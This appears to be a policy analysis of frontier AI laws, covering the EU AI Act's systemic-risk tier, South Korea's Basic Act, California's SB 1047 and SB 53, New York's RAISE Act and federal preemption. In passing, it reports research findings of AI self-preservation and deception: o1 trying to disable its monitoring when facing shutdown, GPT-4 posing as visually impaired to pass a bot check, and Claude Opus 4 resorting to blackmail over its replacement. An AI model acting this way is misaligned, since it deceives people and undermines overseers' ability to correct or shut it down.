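Trilogues began on the day of Parliament's vote, but the negotiators spent the first months mostly on other parts of the Act. The stricter tier appeared in a paper that the Spanish presidency circulated on 17 October 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The paper proposed transparency duties for all foundation models and additional duties for "very capable" ones, meaning those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and that researchers might not yet fully understand.

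The presidency argued that poorly understood capabilities deserve extra caution. It mentioned possible risks to life and public health, and harm to democracy through mass disinformation, but pointed to no event in which a model had caused any of these.

Because no one could reliably measure such capabilities, the presidency proposed using training compute as a proxy. It suggested setting the threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the law would apply to the leading models when it took effect. It acknowledged that the calculations came from very recent research, covered only language models, and would become outdated as training became more efficient.

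For that reason, exceeding the compute threshold would create only a presumption that a model was very capable. A provider could try to show otherwise, and a new AI Office could classify a model below the threshold as very capable after an investigation. Both ideas remained in the Act.

Other parts of the October plan did not become law. Outside experts approved by the AI Office would have attacked very capable models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), and providers would have sent the results to the Office. Independent auditors would have checked compliance. The plan also had a separate category for widely used systems, with possible thresholds of 10,000 business customers or 45 million end users.

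### Three governments object

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this approach on 18 November 2023, a year after governments had settled the Council's position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* mainly argues that risk comes from how people apply AI rather than from the technology itself, that Europe should not write "un-tested norms" into law, and that the rules should allow European companies to compete in what the governments called the global race of AI.

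The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Every developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results, and follow a code of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first, but legislators could add them later if companies repeatedly broke the code. The governments explicitly opposed having two tiers of foundation models.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the governments' paper a U-turn, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes it to pressure from domestic AI companies. The most prominent were Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Commercial interest is a plausible motive, but the governments had not abandoned everything they agreed to in 2022. Their paper still accepted rules for general-purpose systems, which the Council's position had covered, but objected to rules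 for models, which Parliament had introduced.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported limiting the model rules to transparency. It cited Commission data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply when putting a single AI product on the market. This figure was a reason to worry about the Act's burden on small firms that sell AI products, but it was not an estimate of what safety testing would cost a frontier model developer.

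Parliament still wanted the obligations in the law. Brando Benifei, one of the two co-rapporteurs leading its negotiations, said on 15 November that he did not want to leave the matter to later implementing rules. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the obligations.

In the next presidency paper, dated 28 November, the Council of the EU (2023) set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the number President Biden had used in an executive order four weeks earlier. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also have been presumed to have a significant market impact. The term "systemic risk" now defined the upper tier. The Council removed vetted red-testers and independent auditors from the duties and let companies show compliance through codes of practice.

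### The December bargain

The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and ended around midnight on 8 December, so accounts date the deal to either the 8th or the 9th. Gstrein and colleagues describe an unprecedented 36-hour negotiation. In January the Council presidency explained the result to national ambassadors in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2024). It said the threshold of 10^25 was higher than Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's negotiating mandate.

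The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 affected which existing models the rules would cover. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, as having passed 10^25. Estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful of others above that threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered none of them. The EU's number came from an estimate of where the frontier would be, which negotiators then bargained over, and not from research showing that models become dangerous at that point.

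Parliament got binding rules for models, a lower threshold and central enforcement by the AI Office. The governments that wanted a lighter approach got codes of practice, which the presidency expected industry to develop, and a year in which the Commission could not fine model providers. The November draft would have required every provider to evaluate its model, but in the final text negotiators limited that duty to providers of models with systemic risk.

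The draft *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated 6 December 2023, exempted freely licensed models with public weights from most of the rules, but not from the duties for systemic risk. The final Act kept this approach.

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### How much did ChatGPT change?

Drafts of the AI Act support part of the common account that ChatGPT caught the EU unprepared and forced it to rewrite the law. CSIS writes that the EU "scrambled" to modify the law, and Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators.

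| Element | First draft to include it | Before or after ChatGPT | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose systems | French presidency, May 2022 | Before | Reduced mainly to helping companies downstream comply |
| Duties for the models themselves | Parliament, June 2023 | After | Kept |
| Stricter tier with a compute trigger | Spanish presidency, October 2023 | After | Kept, at 10^25 |
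| Vetted outside red-teaming and independent audits | Spanish presidency, October 2023 | After | Dropped |
| Trigger based on number of users | Spanish presidency, October 2023 | After | Became one factor the Commission may consider |
| Code of practice as a way to comply | Spanish presidency, November 2023 | After | Kept |

France put general-purpose AI on the EU's agenda half a year before ChatGPT was released, and the Council had also agreed on rules for it by then. Everything that makes the Act a frontier AI law came after the release, including the focus on models, the compute threshold and the concept of systemic risk. ChatGPT therefore did not cause the general-purpose rules as a whole, but without it the Council's 2022 text would not have led to much the same law.

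The timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused the later additions. By October 2023 legislators had also seen the more capable GPT-4 and heard many public warnings from AI researchers. The argument for the upper tier concerned future models with poorly understood abilities, and ChatGPT's original model, GPT-3.5, was probably too small to belong in it. Uuk argues that ChatGPT made an existing problem politically impossible to ignore. That fits the drafts well for the move towards regulating models. It explains less about why negotiators settled on a special tier for the largest ones. (Whether a popular product can count as a focusing event is a separate matter, since its release harmed nobody in the relevant sense.)

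### The advantage of a bill already in progress

The political agreement came less than eight weeks after the first Spanish outline of the upper tier. A new law could hardly have moved that fast, because the Commission would have had to draft a proposal, normally with an impact assessment, and Parliament and the Council would each have had to form a position on it. In 2023 all three institutions already had negotiating teams, a text and a date for the final meeting.

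Adding the model rules to an existing bill also made opposing them riskier. France, Germany and Italy could have stopped a separate law on frontier models just by preventing agreement. Blocking these rules risked the whole AI Act, which they said they supported and which also contained rules on biometric surveillance, hiring software and medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing warned at the time that their stance could jeopardise the entire Act. Supporters of the model rules faced the same risk, so both sides had a reason to settle.

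In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open when frontier models became a concern. Advocates of rules for these models only had to persuade negotiators to change a bill that was likely to pass, rather than campaign for a new law.

The Commission had prepared its original impact assessment for a bill about uses of AI. Because negotiators moved quickly, the upper tier went through the last stage of negotiation without a comparable public assessment. The three governments therefore had reason to call the norms untested. Legislators dealt with this partly by leaving details for later.

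### The fight moves to the code of practice

The 2023 compromise left open how strict the duties would be in practice, so companies, researchers and campaigners kept arguing over the code. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting, according to Uuk. The Council presidency had expected industry to develop such codes, but the AI Office appointed independent experts to write this one. They finished on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

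CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluations and that the idea is controversial in Europe. The final code generally expects signatories to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Negotiators had dropped outside evaluation in November 2023, and the experts brought it back in a weaker, voluntary form.

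Companies were divided over the rules. In early July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic harm, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

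### What the digital omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The most important change would delay the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

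The proposal also gave the AI Office more power to supervise systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Governments and Parliament were still arguing about that power in April 2026. By then they had agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, as the Council of the EU (2026) reported. The ban responded to harm that was already happening, and once again legislators used a bill already under negotiation. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and national ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU.

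The omnibus left the core duties for frontier models in place. *Complete legal library*, an unofficial edition of the amended Act, still has six articles in its chapter on general-purpose models. More importantly, the omnibus did not postpone the start of enforcement in August 2026, as Uuk confirmed after Parliament and the Council adopted the changes.

The amendments therefore delayed much of the Act's original core but let its late addition go ahead. Frontier developers already had a finished code and were working under the rules, while thousands of companies were still waiting for standards on high-risk systems, so the different treatment does not mean that EU legislators had come to see catastrophic risk as more urgent than discrimination. The outcome shows that rules based on expected harm can survive a period of deregulation when they cover few companies and the largest of those have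 already agreed to comply.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

In South Korea, too, duties for the largest models were a small part of a broader law. Members of the National Assembly had proposed AI bills since 2020, but none passed before the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In the new Assembly, the science and technology committee merged 19 bills into one. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The parties agreed on little else at the time, just over three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law.

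The case for the law was largely economic. The law's purpose clause combines protecting people's rights and dignity with national competitiveness, and much of the text concerns support for research, data centres and small companies. The science ministry presented it as a step towards making South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. Supporters also argued that clear rules would help the public trust AI and encourage businesses to invest in it.

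Diplomacy had also given AI safety some momentum. In May 2024 South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories and describes the commitments as among the lightest of the frameworks it compared. The Basic Act created a binding duty to manage the risks of high-compute systems but left the compute threshold to a later decree.

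Sexual deepfakes, many of them depicting schoolgirls, became a national scandal in South Korea in the summer of 2024. The scandal strengthened the case for the Act's requirement to label AI-generated content, but it had little to do with the Act's duties for high-compute systems, because people can make such images with models far below the compute threshold.

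## How did California get from a vetoed bill to SB 53?

California legislators had no AI bill already under negotiation to amend, and the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law failed. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. No AI disaster happened in between, so the explanation must lie in what did change: the evidence available to officials, the politics, and the bill itself, which changed most.

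### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to a July 2025 staff analysis of its successor, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to prevent that. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

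An outside auditor would have checked compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the list of covered models. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train such a model.

The penalties depended largely on harm. If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

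The Senate first passed the bill 32–1. According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener then amended it substantially on industry advice, removing a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The amended bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9.

Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Elon Musk. Anthropic had asked for changes, and after the August amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also names the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the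 critics. The lobbying was intense because the bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of a federal law (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

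Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted officials to study where the technology was heading before they wrote the rules, and he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

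The worry about small models is a reason to cover more developers, while the complaint about settings is a reason to regulate uses, as the European Commission first proposed. Regulating uses would do little about a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because that danger does not depend on which business has installed the model. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

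The blogger thezvi noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards SB 1047 required mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 later kept that part of the bill and dropped most of the rest.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would produce the missing analysis. Google thanked him and said it looked forward to working with the initiative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

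### What counts as evidence

Li led the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but answered Newsom's demand for evidence.

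Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should include more than observed harm, because otherwise nobody could have evidence about a new kind of catastrophe until it happened. Their broader definition includes scientific theory, modelling, simulation, comparison with past technologies, and adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

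Forecasts have a stronger basis in the nuclear example than in AI, because physicists can calculate what a bomb will do from well-tested theory, while the group itself acknowledged that the science of evaluating AI is immature. The group's broader definition counts forecasts as evidence, but it does not settle how much weight a legislator should give them.

The group drew much of its case from history. By 1976 researchers were warning that most operating systems were hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Newspapers covered it widely and a court convicted Morris, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time and did not change the underlying design. Commercial users later inherited the same weaknesses.

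The group used the tobacco industry to argue for compulsory disclosure. Cigarette makers confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. In 1998 the largest companies settled with state attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

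Oil companies were the clearest example of a harm being forecast before it happened. A 1968 report for their trade association described a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic, and Exxon's researchers later predicted the course of global warming fairly accurately, but in public the companies emphasised doubt. The group concluded that governments should take simulations seriously and have independent experts check what companies say about their own risks.

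It also discussed pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of safety regulation that let an industry keep growing. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but a 1984 poll found that 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws.

These histories are better evidence for disclosure than for acting on forecasts. Smokers and drivers were already dying when governments stepped in, so only climate change, and to some extent internet security, involved warnings about future harm. The early warnings also proved right in each of the three main cases. The group did not examine any case in which the feared harm never happened, so we can't tell from its work how often early regulation turns out to be a mistake.

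The report also described what AI developers had found since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In one experiment, researchers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that it would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and 5% of the time it tried to disable the mechanism monitoring it. Much of this evidence of what models could do came from the companies that a law would regulate, and none of it involved real-world harm.

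Since the evidence was incomplete, the group favoured policies that would produce more of it. It recommended public disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting harmful events. This made a modest law easier to defend, because a state that is unsure how dangerous frontier models are can justify asking developers what they know more easily than it can justify banning a model.

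### SB 53 grows and then shrinks

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. That version also began planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The committee's staff reasoned that employees often see a danger first and that most government bodies lack the expertise to find it without them. The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May.

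Wiener expanded SB 53 on 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported and days after the US Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a plan to block state AI laws. The expanded bill would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report serious incidents to the attorney general. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new duties would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law.

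A week later, the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill further. Its amendments required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. They also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but did not require them to have that ability. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue were exempted.

Legislators made most of their concessions in amendments of 5 September, about a week before the final votes. A second staff analysis with the same title, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists more than ten ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection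 for contractors, including the outside specialists who test models for dangerous behaviour, and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. Developers would send their assessments of internal-use risks to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

One change made the law broader, since the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people to more than 50.

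Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the July text, any theft of a frontier model's weights counted, as did a loss of control that only damaged property. The September text required death or bodily injury in both cases. The definition of catastrophic risk had also covered cyberattacks that people carried out with a model's help, but the final version covers only those by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Although legislators were acting in anticipation of harm, in the last weeks they limited most of the law's incident reports to harm that had already happened.

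The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8. No senator had voted against the whistleblower bill in May, so it lost some support when the new duties were added, even in reduced form. Industry groups made a last attempt to stop it, but Newsom had already hinted in a public conversation with Bill Clinton that he would sign, according to Government Technology.

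The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes the working group's three leaders as saying that the law "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify". Their caution was warranted, because the law had lost the audits that would have provided much of the verification.

SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It uses the same compute threshold, so it still leaves out the small, specialised models that had worried him. It also reserves most duties for companies with high revenue, although the working group had cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size. But SB 53 imposes lighter duties on the developers it covers, so that change probably mattered more to Newsom's decision than the new evidence did, although he could reasonably reply that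 uncertain evidence justifies only light duties.

### The harms that legislators had in view

The September analysis distinguishes harms that AI had already caused, such as deepfakes, bias and invasions of privacy, from "less-established risks" such as the loss of human control. SB 53 is about the second group, and for these the committee's staff cited experiments:

- **Biological weapons.** In an exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour.
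- **Chemical weapons.** In 2022 researchers changed a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents.
- **Loss of control.** GPT-4 claimed to be a visually impaired person in order to get a human to solve a test meant to block bots. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail after reading that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair.

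The July analysis said that Claude "blackmailed the engineer", while the September version said that Claude had indicated an intent to do so. Both versions noted that the behaviour occurred in a research setting.

The chemical example supports Newsom's veto message better than it supports the bill. The drug-discovery system was a small, specialised model far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would not have applied to it.

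The staff also mentioned real events, including AI-generated calls that impersonated President Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and a secret experiment in which researchers used bots to try to persuade Reddit users. These events illustrated the dangers of manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover.

### What California gave up

| | SB 1047, passed 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
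|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess the model before release and make reasonable efforts at safeguards | Publish testing procedures and results | Publish a framework and summaries of assessments |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Explain any decision to release | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the system | Disclose whether it can | No requirement |
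| Outside audits | Required | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, if a model does harm or poses an imminent risk | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Updating who is covered | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Computing clusters | Must screen customers | No duty | No duty |

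The change to penalties was probably the largest concession. SB 1047 would have penalised a developer for what its model did, whereas SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to publish or report what the law requires, tell the truth or follow its own framework. A developer that did all of those things would owe no penalty under SB 53 even if its model caused a disaster, though victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

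Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation, that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns, supports this account. It is harder to establish who requested which amendments. When San Francisco Public Press reporters asked Wiener why legislators had made the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office later said it could not name the people and organisations involved (*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

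Others thought the narrowing improved the law. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, welcomed the decision to require disclosure rather than impose technical mandates or approval before release. It argued that because experts have not agreed on standards for dangerous AI behaviour, the state should first collect the information it needs to write better rules.

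The think tank also warned that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality and that a fixed compute threshold will become outdated. It noted that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using one-eighth as much computing power, and the law would not apply.

The two assessments differ mostly in what they compare SB 53 with. SB 53 is far weaker than SB 1047, but SB 1047 never took effect, and until SB 53 no American law required frontier developers to have or follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. A law with the July audits might also have been possible, since the committee had approved them 10–0, but no one can know whether Newsom would have signed it.

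### Why developers accepted SB 53

SB 53 required little that the leading developers were not already doing. In its letter of support, quoted in the September analysis, Anthropic said that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. The bill's sponsors made the same point to reassure legislators, calling the requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025).

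A company might still want such a law because voluntary safety work puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals stop doing the same. Anthropic argued that without one, developers of increasingly powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A law that holds every large developer to its own published framework reduces that pressure.

Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said the choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow", which is an argument for legislating before an incident. But a developer can make that argument more comfortably when the law lets it write its own safety rules and limits the penalty to $1 million.

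Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not campaign for SB 53, but both responded favourably after Newsom signed it. OpenAI valued the provision that lets California accept compliance with a federal standard. In 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

The industry's trade associations were less accommodating. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, these three objected to $1 million penalties for what might be paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct any violation. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek and the working group's warning about thresholds based on company size. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications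 Industry Association, so their own public positions may not reflect all the lobbying done on their behalf.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, said the new law had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups but still objected to regulating how companies develop the technology. In *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Lima-Strong quotes Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, who wanted the federal government to lead instead and said recent talks with the House and Senate about a national standard were encouraging.

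## Why did New York and Illinois follow while Washington tried to stop the states?

New York only partly followed California. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, and the New York bill was much stricter. It later came to resemble SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul made that a condition of signing it. Illinois then started from the text the two states shared and added the outside audits both had dropped. Meanwhile, Congress considered banning state AI laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge them.

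### The bill that New York passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. In a memo quoted by MultiState, Bores wrote that AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill as introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required all four measures and prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

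Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections from New York's RAISE Act before the vote. Bores's office said that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The text that passed, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 6953-B, does not require an audit, although DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists one among the Act's requirements and Cooley describes the original law as having one.

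The June bill still went well beyond what California later enacted. It kept the ban on deploying dangerous models and required developers to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt. If someone stole a model's weights, or a model acted on its own without a user's request, the developer had to tell the state within 72 hours, provided that the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

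Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, based his case for the bill mainly on forecasts and test results. He compared it to requiring seat belts and airbags, cited the International AI Safety Report, and pointed to OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He also argued that companies' voluntary safety plans needed legal force so that no company would gain by cutting corners.

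### The moratorium fails in the Senate

When New York voted, the US Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. This was a form of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under a later version, states that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing access to a $42 billion programme for extending broadband. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

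Opponents of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year version that would have exempted certain state laws. Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the final voting session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

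California and New York kept their freedom to regulate frontier models largely thanks to people who were worried about other harms. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended the states' power to deal with robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Blackburn had been concerned about children's safety and privacy. The senators who voted to strike the moratorium were not endorsing laws on catastrophic risk.

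### Hochul replaces the text

New York's legislature can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, and the RAISE Act reached Hochul only in December, as Berman and Oberfield note. The bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York governors can also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it.

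Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an initial stalemate because she treated this as her best offer and the legislators would not accept so much weakening. MultiState writes that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused. The two sides compromised, and she signed the June text on 19 December. In March 2026, the legislature passed the promised amendment, which repealed the article just added to state law and replaced it with a new one.

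| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered as such |
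| Harm the law addresses | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | The same | No ban |
| Outside audits | Annual | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Incidents to report | Events that show an increased risk of critical harm | The same, plus critical harm itself | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
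| Maximum penalty | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million. Coverage also came to depend on revenue instead of computing costs. This could exclude two groups the sponsors had wanted to cover, AI companies that raise billions from investors but earn little and Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. The lower casualty threshold was the main change that broadened the law.

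The sponsors won some things back. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and its rule that the 72 hours can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk, where Hochul's draft had asked only how they "approach" it. She also agreed to a new state office with the power to make rules and to a higher penalty for repeat violations. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

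Consistency for companies explains why Hochul wanted California's rules better than her stated objection to the June bill does. In her approval message, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", which may explain why she wanted clearer rules but not why she chose California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that differences between the two bills had raised concern about a compliance patchwork. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the state's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards reducing that patchwork.

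When New York copied SB 53, it also accepted the concessions that opponents had won in California the previous September, including the narrower incident reports. New York's legislators had voted for a broader bill, but Hochul adopted California's text instead.

### The December executive order

Eight days before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order that tried to achieve part of what the Senate had refused. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces it. The order complains of "50 discordant" state standards and gives federal agencies several ways to act against them:

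- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make the states on the list ineligible for certain broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
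- White House advisers must draft legislation for Congress to override state laws more widely.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. But the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and disclosure is the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order exempts child safety, states' own use of AI and most rules on data centres from the proposed legislation, but not catastrophic risk.

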